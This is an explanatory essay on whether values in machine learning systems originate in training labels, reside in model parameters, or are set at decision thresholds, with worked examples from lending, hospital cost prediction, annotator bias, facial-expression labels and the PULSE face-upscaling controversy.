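# Where Values Reside in Machine Learning Systems: Training Data or Model Parameters

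## What does it mean to say that a value is in the data or in the model?

Machine learning builds computer systems from examples, rather than from hand-written rules as in ordinary programming. Lenders use these systems to score loan applicants, employers to sort job applications, and hospitals to choose patients for extra care. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are built the same way from text.

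Machine learning systems favour some outcomes, people or opinions over others. A lending system may reject reliable borrowers from one group more often than those from another, and a chatbot may consistently lean one way on political questions. Researchers disagree about where such tendencies come from and where to correct them. Some point to the training data and the people who label it. Others hold that developers can set and change a system's values in the trained model, regardless of the training data.

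For people, a value is a standard by which they treat some outcomes, people or opinions as better than others. Saying that a model has a value can mean that its outputs show a stable tendency to favour some outcomes, people or opinions, which anyone can check. The dispute does not depend on the hard question of whether a model can have standards of any kind.

### From examples to decisions

Suppose a lender wants to automate its loan decisions and has files on past applicants. Each file serves as a training example, made up of features, such as income, debts and postcode, and a label. The label is the answer attached to the example, in this case 1 if the applicant repaid and 0 if not. Sometimes the label records an event, as it does here. Often a person or another model assigns it, which developers call annotation.

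The model is a formula that turns features into a score R between 0 and 1. A simple one multiplies each feature by a number, adds up the results and converts the total to a score in that range. The multipliers are the model's parameters, also called weights. They start random or at zero, so the first scores are useless.

To improve them, the lender needs a measure of how wrong the scores are, called a loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. An applicant who repaid and had a score of 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the loss, while one who defaulted with the same score adds 2.30. Training is the search for parameters that make the total small. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, an account of generative models in the language of control engineering, write the basic step as

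θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for a small step size. The gradient ∇L(θ) gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter grows, so every parameter moves a little way downhill. The computer repeats the step over batch after batch of examples.

In the lender's simple model, a training step on one example changes each weight by η(y − R)x, where y is the label, R is the applicant's score, and x is the feature that the weight multiplies. Suppose an applicant has a score of 0.6 and lives in a certain postcode, which the file records as x = 1. If the label is 1, the weight on that postcode rises by 0.4η. If a careless or prejudiced official entered 0 for the same person, the weight falls by 0.6η, because the formula uses the recorded label whether or not it is right.

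To turn the score R into a decision, the lender picks a threshold t and approves everyone with R > t. Its choice of t depends on how bad it thinks a default is compared with turning away a good customer, and the files cannot determine that comparison. So even this small system includes a value judgement that is in neither the training data nor the parameters.

### The stages of a language model

A language model trains on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The features are the tokens so far and the label is the next token, so ordinary text already contains its labels. Training differs from the lender's case in its scale and in having several stages. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe each stage as solving the same kind of optimisation problem with a different loss and dataset.

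Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage, and it produces the base model. A base model continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model released by Meta, given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produces the right name, then continues with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a string of loosely related facts.

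Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. Developers often do this through a reward model, a second model trained on the comparisons to score answers, though some methods use the comparisons directly. A third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, scores answers with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

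The order and size of the stages vary. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), for example, describes a family of six open models. The team pretrained the largest, which has about 379 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. It then trained the model on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, a stage developers call mid-training. Next, the team trained five separate specialists by reinforcement learning, merged their parameters into one model, and finished with supervised fine-tuning on about 330 billion tokens, roughly a fiftieth of the pretraining total.

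All of these stages adjust the same set of numbers, the model's parameters. These stay fixed when someone uses the finished model, and they hold whatever lasting effect each stage had.

### Fairness for the lender

A claim that the lender's system favours one group needs a test. Suppose the applicants are 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. In group A, 800 would repay a loan; in group B, 600 would. The figures in this example are invented, but the pattern is common.

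| Group and threshold | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|
| A, threshold 0.5 | 720 of 800 (90%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| B, threshold 0.5 | 420 of 600 (70%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| B, threshold 0.4 | 540 of 600 (90%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 76% of group A and 46% of group B, so it fails. But a lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would also fail, because it would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B. A lender could also pass by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. For these reasons, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two other criteria, which compare approval rates among people with the same repayment outcome.

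Write Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, Ŷ = 1 for an approval, and G for the applicant's group. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay get loans at the same rate in every group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The vertical bar reads "given that". Equalised odds adds the same condition for people who would default, so that wrong approvals are equally common too:

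Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

With a single threshold of 0.5, the lender violates equal opportunity because 90% of group A's repayers get loans and only 70% of group B's do. If it lowers the threshold for group B to 0.4, the two rates match and equal opportunity holds. Equalised odds still fails, because the lender now approves 30% of group B's defaulters and 20% of group A's.

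Hardt and colleagues call both criteria oblivious because they depend only on decisions, outcomes and group membership, so anyone can check them without inspecting the model. The outcomes are the weak point, because a real lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid and has to use whatever label it recorded in place of Y.

### Origin, storage and control

Suppose instead that the labels in the old files came from loan officers' judgements of who was a good risk, and that the officers marked down sound applicants from group B. This is label bias, a systematic gap between the labels recorded for a group and the correct ones. The trained model gives group B lower scores than it should. Where does the value behind those lower scores reside?

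This question combines three separate ones. The first is about origin, or what caused the tendency. Here the officers caused it through the labels. The second is about storage, or where the tendency is now. Even if the officers have retired and the lender has deleted the files, the model still scores group B too low because the tendency is in its parameters. The model doesn't need a parameter for group membership to do this. Hardt and colleagues point out that removing the group from the files does little good when other features predict it. If group B lives mostly in a few postcodes, negative weights on those postcodes also lower the group's scores.

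Another sense is control, meaning the place where someone can most effectively change the tendency. The lender could correct the labels and retrain the model, or it could lower the threshold for group B, which changes neither the labels nor the parameters. The best option depends partly on who is making the change. A bank that bought its scoring model from a supplier may have no access to the training data and may be able to change only the threshold.

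So a value can originate in labels, be stored in parameters and be changed at the threshold. Arguments about "data or model" often treat evidence about one of these three questions as an answer to another. Changing the threshold may work even if the data were biased, and relabelling may not be the best remedy even if the officers were prejudiced. None of the three answers settles who is to blame, which the philosopher Catherine Stinson treats as a separate matter from where a bias is located.

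### Values that nobody intended

Philosophers of technology were asking whether objects can contain values well before machine learning made the question pressing. Ibo van de Poel gave one of the more careful answers, first for artefacts in general and then for AI. He distinguishes between intended values, which the designers were aiming at, realised values, which come about when people use the thing, and embodied values, which are in the thing itself. On his account, a thing embodies a value if its designers made it for that value and its proper use serves the value because they designed it that way.

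A sea dike embodies safety because engineers designed it to protect people from floods, and it does so because of that design. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing because nobody designed it for that purpose. A badly made pacemaker does not embody well-being because it doesn't serve the patient's well-being, even though its designers meant it to.

The middle category is needed because neither intentions nor results are enough on their own. People with good intentions can still make a useless product. Results can come from misuse or bad luck, so a single crash does not prove that a self-driving car's design is unsafe.

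The lender's bias is a hard case for this test. Nobody designed the system to disadvantage group B, so by van de Poel's account the system does not embody that disadvantage, however regularly it occurs. He acknowledges the problem in a similar case, a recommender system that traps its users in echo chambers though its makers did not intend it to. Dropping the condition about intentions would mean that the bread knife embodies killing, along with every other use anyone might find for it. He instead says that the recommender fails to embody certain good values, and that its designers have a duty to redesign it once a harm occurs systematically.

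That is a reasonable way to assign duties, but it is less helpful for finding where a tendency resides. Van de Poel accepts that a system that picks up its values from its surroundings initially embodies none. On that reading, a base model would embody almost nothing of what it absorbed from trillions of tokens of web text. Yet the tendencies it absorbed persist across conversations, and a developer who wants to remove them has to find what carries them. For questions of storage and control, the thinner sense of "value", a stable tendency of the outputs, works better because it applies whether or not anyone intended the tendency.

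### The objection from co-production

Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, reject the idea that values are things inside an artefact, and they name van de Poel as an example of this confusion. In their view, values are what people hold important. They are social and shift with interpretation, so a string of ones and zeros is not the kind of thing that can contain them. People attribute values to a system because of what it does among other people. Technology and society produce those values jointly, which scholars call co-production.

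The best case for locating values outside the code is a study of job advertising by Lambrecht and Tucker. An advertisement for careers in science and engineering, written to be gender-neutral, reached fewer women than men on a social network. The network auctioned each slot to advertisers, and sellers of consumer goods prized young women as an audience, so it cost more to show them any advertisement. The skew came from the auction, the advertisers' budgets and shoppers' habits, and nobody could have found it by searching the program for a preference for men.

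Johnson and Verdicchio also discuss Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system. Its designers meant it to protect Israeli lives, but others see it as a tool of domination. They ask whether the system loses the value of protection when Hamas finds a tactic that gets missiles through, even though its code has not changed. Van de Poel could reply that the embodied value is still there and only the realised value has lapsed, much as a sea dike still embodies safety when a freak storm overtops it.

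Johnson and Verdicchio argue mostly about code, so it is unclear how much of their objection applies to trained models. Nobody writes parameters the way programmers write code; training sets them from records of what people did. If a second bank with similar customers uses a copy of the lender's parameters, group B will get the same low scores there, although the officers who caused them never worked at that bank. Some part of the copied parameters produces those scores, and a developer would have to change it to correct them, even if one declines to call it a value.

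Whether a model's parameters are unfair depends on more than the parameters. Equal opportunity compares rates among actual applicants, so the same model with the same threshold can satisfy it in one town and violate it in the next if the applicants differ. The parameters carry a tendency, which becomes discrimination only in combination with a population and a judgement about what matters.

### Three ways to correct a trained model

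A post-hoc correction is any change to a system's behaviour after its first training. Developers have three broad kinds to choose from.

They can change the outputs without changing the parameters. The lender does this when it sets a separate threshold for group B, which is a form of post-processing. A chatbot's operator does it with a filter that blocks certain answers. Amo Alonso and Pavone favour a related approach, in which a controller monitors and corrects the model as it runs. They favour it because the right behaviour often depends on the user, the task and the setting, and no training procedure can cover every combination in advance.

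Developers can also train the model further on new examples, comparisons or rewards, which is the usual method for language models. The new examples are data that somebody chose, though people tend to count this method as evidence that values can be set "in the model" because it changes the parameters. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview written for engineers, lists unrepresentative labellers and almost entirely English data among the limitations of supervised instruction tuning, and a narrow pool of labellers among those of learning from human feedback. A developer who uses these methods to remove a leaning that came from web text replaces it with the judgements of a much smaller group of people.

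Those judgements need not come directly from people. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, notes that example answers for fine-tuning can come from human annotators or from another model. Pretraining text can now come from models too. The K2 Team produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for its pretraining data. If a model that helped write such text had a leaning, the leaning may have been in that model's parameters before it was in anyone's training data. It is therefore unhelpful to treat data and parameters as mutually exclusive, at least when asking where a value originated.

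The remaining option is to edit the parameters directly. In the lender's simple model, that could mean finding the weight on a postcode and setting it to zero. A language model has billions of unlabelled parameters, so developers instead work with differences between whole sets of them. A task vector, for example, is the parameters after a stage of training minus the parameters before it. Developers can add it to a model, scale it or subtract it. The K2 Team used similar arithmetic to combine its five specialists. The merge took a few minutes and kept most of what each specialist had gained, and the team then used the final round of supervised fine-tuning to work on the gaps that testing revealed. But the specialists were themselves the product of earlier training, in which automatic checks chosen by the team determined which behaviour counted as success.

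## How do values get into training labels?

Before anyone can label an example, somebody has to decide what the label should record and which answers to allow. Annotators, who are usually paid, apply those decisions, and a developer settles their disagreements. Each step involves a judgement about what matters, even if the people making it consider it a technical detail.

### What to predict

The lender labelled its past applicants by whether they repaid. It could have labelled them by profit instead, and a model trained on profit might favour people who run up late fees. As with the threshold, the lender cannot work out from the files alone which label it should use.

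The best-known study of this choice, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

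The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their medical costs for the following year. It did not use race as a feature. The researchers had scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, so they could compare the scores with later costs and later health.

The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

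The two results are compatible because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, childcare and distrust of doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor and found that patients took up more preventive care when the doctor was Black. Because of this spending gap, an accurate forecast of cost will understate how ill Black patients are.

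The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on the same features, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
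| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the disparity originated in the label. A more widely quoted figure from the study, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The rise shows how far the original scores were from being equal for equally ill patients, but no retrained model reached 46.5%.

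Doctors could have corrected for the algorithm when they chose whom to enrol, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

Predicting cost was defensible, because the programme existed partly to save money and sick people do tend to cost more. But a hospital that wants to help the sickest patients has a reason to select them by health instead. The manufacturer put spending ahead of illness by choosing cost as the label, whether or not anyone there thought of it that way. A count of chronic conditions is slanted too, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed.

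The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to test a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. Later work developed routine checks for this problem. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has developers check whether their target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compares candidate labels on a small sample, in this case 1,024 patients, to find the least biased one. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the cost label would have passed conventional validity tests, because it reliably measured how much care people used. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*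 examines how the choice of features, as well as the label, affects which patients a model selects in the same case.

### Categories and instructions

An organisation that asks people to label data also has to supply the possible answers. For HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 online posts, annotators chose between hate speech, offensive and normal. Two popular datasets for chatbot safety use only "safe" and "unsafe". Many facial-expression datasets use six basic emotions plus neutral, so an annotator who sees a mixture of anger and surprise has to pick one. A model trained on these labels cannot learn distinctions that the categories leave out.

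The instructions then tell annotators how to apply the categories. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that requesters' values reach the data through these instructions. Technology companies, mostly in rich Western countries, define the tasks, and most of the annotators live in poorer countries. The annotators sort content from and about other societies, using those societies' categories. They seldom have a way to challenge an instruction they think is wrong, so the paying client decides what a label means.

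Fixed categories also become outdated. Smart and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ian Hacking's observation that people change in response to the classifications available to them, which in turn changes the classifications, while a dataset keeps the old ones. The paper relies on other researchers' fieldwork and has no experiment of its own, so it describes how values can get into labels without measuring how much they affect them.

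No set of instructions covers every case, so annotators sometimes have to make personal judgements. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule against "offensive language", which does not settle whether a teacher may quote some. Training does not entirely remove the differences between annotators' judgements. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of how moderation systems handle reclaimed slurs, cites earlier work in which trained amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than trained experts did.

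### Who does the rating

Human feedback can change a model a great deal, so it matters if the labellers come from a narrow group. *Large Language Models* reports that labellers preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback, to answers from GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. People from other communities might have preferred different answers.

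*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examines how raters' beliefs relate to their ratings. In the study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five of the posts were hostile to Black people, five were harmless and written in African American English, and five contained swearing. Participants then answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a standard scale of racist beliefs.

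People who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was strong, at −0.57 on a scale where −1 and 1 are perfect relationships and 0 is none. Racist beliefs were therefore associated with about a third of the variation in ratings (the square of the correlation). Conservatives also gave these posts lower racism ratings (−0.44), while people who thought hate speech was harmful gave higher ones (0.53). Black and White participants differed less than one might expect, with average offensiveness ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

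The result for African American English is much weaker than its reputation suggests. People with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation. In a follow-up with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservatives rated such posts as more offensive and more racist. Black and White raters did not differ significantly on these posts in either study.

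Sap and colleagues also checked whether scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector, reflected a particular group's views. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who held more racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who held fewer. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the team called this part of the study a pilot. Even a significant difference would not have shown that the detector's annotators caused it, because nobody retrained the detector on other people's labels.

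### Relabelling faces

In *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, Chen and Joo (2021) retrained a model. Psychologists had found that observers tend to see women's faces as happier than men's even when the smiles are equally strong. Chen and Joo suspected that this stereotype had entered the datasets used to train expression recognisers.

A dataset might contain more "happy" women simply because more of the women in it were smiling. To separate that possibility from bias in the labels, the researchers used a standard system for coding facial muscle movements, which defines happiness as raised cheeks with raised lip corners. Unbiased labels should then satisfy

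Pr(labelled happy | muscle movements, man) = Pr(labelled happy | muscle movements, woman)

This resembles equalised odds, but it tests the labels instead of a model's decisions. Software detected the muscle movements. An earlier check on 24,600 expert-coded images had found the software equally accurate for men and women.

In ExpW, a set of 91,793 faces from the web, annotators labeled similar expressions differently for women and men. Among faces with raised lip corners but no raised cheeks, they marked 77% of the women and 66% of the men as happy. Anger showed the opposite pattern, with men more likely to get the label.

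For each combination of muscle movements, the researchers then relabelled some randomly chosen "unhappy" men as happy and some "happy" women as unhappy, until the rates matched. They trained one recogniser on the original data and another on the relabelled data, and tested both on laboratory photographs in which equal shares of men and women were happy.

| Training labels | Women classified as happy | Men classified as happy | Gap |
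|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.2% | 33.4% | 5.7 points |
| Relabelled | 36.6% | 36.0% | 0.5 points |

This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the labels and the model's behaviour changed with them. A correlation between raters and a finished model could have other explanations, such as which images the dataset contained. However, Chen and Joo trained the second recogniser on a subset with equal numbers of images for each gender and muscle pattern, and they describe no such balancing for the first, so some of the improvement may have come from the mix of images. The mix is unlikely to explain all of it, because in the paper's other tests, four existing methods aimed mainly at that kind of imbalance left about half or more of the gap.

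Chen and Joo also removed most of the gap without changing the labels. They added a term to the loss that pushed the model to treat faces with the same muscle movements alike. This method still needed a standard from outside the labels, the muscle coding.

### Training on different people's ratings

Newer experiments apply the same idea to language models by varying who supplies the ratings. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. They then fine-tuned separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups and repeated the comparison across seven base models.

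Models trained on women's ratings produced replies about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those of models trained on men's ratings. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised scores for emotional awareness by about 5 points, and so did training on White instead of Black participants' ratings. In each case, the training affected only the quality participants had rated.

These differences are real but modest. Fine-tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 24 points, so having any ratings mattered much more than whose they were. People within each group also disagreed a good deal. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* similarly argues that comparing insiders' and outsiders' views of slurs misses the variety of views inside a community.

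The scoring method makes it harder to tell which models did better. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the replies and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Black and conservative participants had rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants had. Their feedback therefore gave less reason to change the model, and GPT-4o-mini's standard may have been closer to that of the White and liberal participants. The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes the model, but it cannot show whose idea of emotional awareness is correct.

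Many developers use a reward model that someone else has trained, so they never choose the raters. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) had reward models rank the possible answers to opinion-survey questions and compared the rankings with the views of different social groups. How closely they matched depended more on the reward model than on the group. Even so, the models' rankings were consistently closer to some groups' opinions than to others'.

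### Checks and pay

Requesters also decide whose answers to keep. Ali and colleagues accepted only people with an approval rating above 95% on the recruitment platform. They included two questions to check that participants were reading, excluded anyone who finished in under five minutes, and looked for people who gave the same rating to all five qualities of a reply. They discarded about a quarter of their recruits. The remaining participants typically took about ten minutes. The study paid participants roughly $5.50 each, or about $6,000 in total.

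Checks like these remove a lot of careless work, but they rest on assumptions about what a sincere answer looks like. Someone who feels neutral about every quality of a bland reply gives the same answers as someone who clicked without reading. Approval ratings come from earlier requesters, so a worker whose answers often differ from what requesters expect may lose access to later jobs.

Working conditions in commercial annotation are often harsher. Smart and colleagues describe piecework at poverty wages under close surveillance, with few benefits and little chance of forming a union. They also say the field prioritizes agreement between raters over other aspects of quality. Under those conditions, a worker who needs the next task has good reason to guess the expected answer instead of giving an honest one. Smart and colleagues therefore think the study of annotation should address power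 as well as bias.

### Turning disagreement into one answer

Most training methods require one label per example, so developers need a rule for combining ratings, usually majority vote. Suppose 100 people each rate the same 1,000 comments, and 60 of them call every comment acceptable while the other 40 call every comment offensive. Majority vote labels all 1,000 comments acceptable and discards the 40,000 ratings of "offensive". A model that fits these labels will give each comment a probability near 1 of being acceptable, just as it would if nobody had objected.

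One alternative is a soft label, which records the share of raters who gave each answer. Here each comment gets 0.4 for "offensive". If p is the model's probability that a comment is offensive, the loss for each comment becomes

−0.4 log p − 0.6 log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.4, so the model learns to report the division. A platform that removes comments only when p is above 0.5 will still keep all of them. It now has to decide openly how large a minority should be enough to remove a comment, which majority vote had decided for it.

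A soft label still doesn't record which raters objected. It would also be 0.4 if a different 40 people objected to each comment, which might mean that everyone was unsure. In 2022, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran proposed a method that keeps each rater's answers separate. A shared network processes the text, and a separate output layer for each rater, called a head, learns to predict that person's labels. In the example, the same 60 heads would predict "acceptable" and the other 40 would predict "offensive" every time.

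*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared all three approaches on HateXplain, where three people rated each post. Raters disagreed on about half of the posts. On 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, all three raters saw some harm but split between "hate speech" and "offensive".

| Training labels | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Average confidence in errors at the hate/offensive boundary |
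|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| One head per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Separate heads made the model much less overconfident but also less accurate on disputed posts. For those labelled "offensive", accuracy fell from 45% to 25%. Each head also needs enough examples from its annotator, and only 106 annotators had rated at least 50 posts, the minimum the researchers required.

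The test is somewhat unfair to the method. The reference answer for a disputed post is the majority label, so a model scores lower when its answer matches the minority's. The researchers also averaged the heads to get a final answer, which they acknowledge can cancel out the minority views the heads had learned. Another approach, jury learning, requires a developer to choose how much weight each group of annotators receives. It also needs demographic information that HateXplain lacks.

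Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the remedy has to come earlier, by rating harm on a graded scale and recruiting raters from the communities that the posts target. They tested neither change, and they note that reading more abuse can harm raters who are already targets of it.

Some evidence from language models suggests that finer ratings help. When Ali and colleagues trained on five-point ratings, toxicity fell by 24 points, compared with 20 points for a yes-or-no scale. Keeping every rating also worked better than majority vote, which reduced toxicity by only 16 points. Much of this benefit seems to have come from preserving how strongly people felt, rather than from the extra training examples that keeping every rating provides. Averaging the ratings should leave one label per reply, as majority vote does, yet it reduced toxicity by 23 points. Using only replies on which all raters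 agreed reduced toxicity by just 4 points, perhaps because raters had disagreed on 85% of replies, which left few for training.

### Labels written by models

Developers increasingly have language models do the labelling. They write a set of principles or a scoring guide, called a rubric, and a model applies it to each answer. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, was an early example. The approach is cheap and spares people from reading disturbing material. If the developer publishes the principles, outsiders can criticise them.

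The value judgements then come from the people who write the text and the model that interprets it. Ali and colleagues worry that a few developers will fix a narrow set of values in advance. The text also leaves a lot open to interpretation. Oesterling and colleagues quote a principle that calls for answers that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". People disagree about what those words require, and any clarification would favour some people's understanding over others'.

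Labelling models also disagree about which answers are safe. Asking them to explain their decisions is of limited use because, as with people, the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's working rules from the labels. They record which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text, then fit a simple model that uses those concepts to predict whether the annotator will label the text "unsafe". These simple models matched language models' labels more than 80% of the time. When applied to human ratings, the method showed that demographic groups differed systematically in what they treated as unsafe.

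When a model does the labelling, its own training can affect the labels too. AffectNet, another collection of faces, contains about 420,000 images labelled by people and about 540,000 labelled by a network trained on the human labels. Chen and Joo found similar levels of gender bias in both parts, so a model trained on the automatic labels also picks up the annotators' stereotype.

The evidence for language models is weaker. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared how experts and language models judged the political leaning of news articles. On some topics, the estimated effects of sentiment were opposite for two versions of a GPT model that differed only in fine-tuning, but those estimates were not statistically significant. On articles about Donald Trump, more positive coverage made an article seem more right-wing to the experts and all the models.

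### Labels with a right answer

Reasonable people differ on offensiveness and emotional awareness, but other labels have a right answer, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan or a program passed its tests. For these labels, disagreement means that some annotators are wrong, and majority vote is a good way to reduce the error. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. With 100 such annotators who are each right only 60% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time.

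Even in safety labelling, some disagreement is error. For example, annotators told to judge only a chatbot's reply may also judge the user's question. Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training and quality control for such mistakes, clearer wording where the policy is ambiguous, and deliberation where people's values differ. Majority vote handles all three causes of disagreement the same way. The causes overlap, however, because clarifying an ambiguous rule often means choosing between values.

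Muhumuza and colleagues tested whether error could explain the disagreements between annotators in HateXplain. Annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. If careless reading had caused the disagreements, people who disagreed should have highlighted different words. But in 58% of the pairs who split between "hate speech" and "offensive", both people had highlighted at least half of the words that either had highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels. This counts against careless reading, but it does not rule out confusion about what the categories meant. The researchers accept that with only three raters per post, they cannot fully separate different standards from noise.

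The facial-expression study offers some evidence that careful work can fix labels. Chen and Joo found no significant gender bias in two laboratory datasets, and they credit the experts who vet such images. But those datasets are small. In one, women with raised lip corners and no raised cheeks were 10 percentage points more likely than men to be labeled "happy". That gap is about the same as in ExpW, but there were too few such faces to rule out chance.

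Correct labels can still reflect a value judgement, because someone chose what they should measure. The hospital's cost figures came from insurance claims, so there were no annotators to disagree about them. With more careful record-keeping, the algorithm would have predicted cost better but still ranked Black patients below equally ill White patients.

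## Can the learning algorithm add values that the data do not contain?

PULSE, a program created by researchers at Duke University, turns low-resolution faces into sharp ones. In June 2020, a Twitter user gave it a blurred picture of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man. Blurred pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came out looking white, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020).

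PULSE takes a low-resolution photograph of a face and searches for a generated face that matches it when shrunk to the same size. The generated faces come from StyleGAN, a model trained on photographs of real faces to produce realistic ones. Many different faces match the input, so PULSE does not recover the lost detail, and its result depends on what StyleGAN tends to generate and how PULSE searches.

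Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, attributed the result to the training photographs, which mostly showed white people. "ML systems are biased when data is biased," he wrote, adding that the same system would make everyone look African if it had trained on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on ethical AI, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) also quotes a talk in which she said that many people now saw the need for more diverse datasets but understood no more than that.

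Gebru was talking about harms, which depend on who builds a system and what they use it for. LeCun said he had meant only the cause of this particular error. In posts collected by The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, he listed five sources of bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), its training objective, and how people use it. He still considered data the main one. He thought bias had little room to enter in other ways because modern networks learn their own features from raw inputs, whereas older systems relied on features that engineers designed by hand.

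### What counts as the algorithm

Catherine Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, argues that people in this dispute often use the same words for different things. "Algorithm" can mean a piece of mathematics, which nobody could sensibly call unfair, or an entire system in use, such as police face recognition, which can be unfair. Stinson uses a middle sense common in computer science, a set of rules for a specific task. Statisticians may use "bias" to mean a gap between a sample and the population, without implying blame, while in ordinary speech it usually means unfair discrimination.

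Stinson also distinguishes where a bias lies from who is responsible for it. People can collect a skewed dataset without being careless, or build an unfair model despite good intentions. Bias can enter when people choose a problem, collect data, design an algorithm, build a model or use it. When she says that algorithms themselves can be biased, she means bias that enters during algorithm design and model building.

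Her clearest example involves no machine learning. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area sorted children into online classes by alphabetical order of surname. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Surnames differ between ethnic groups. In the 2000 US census, 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people.

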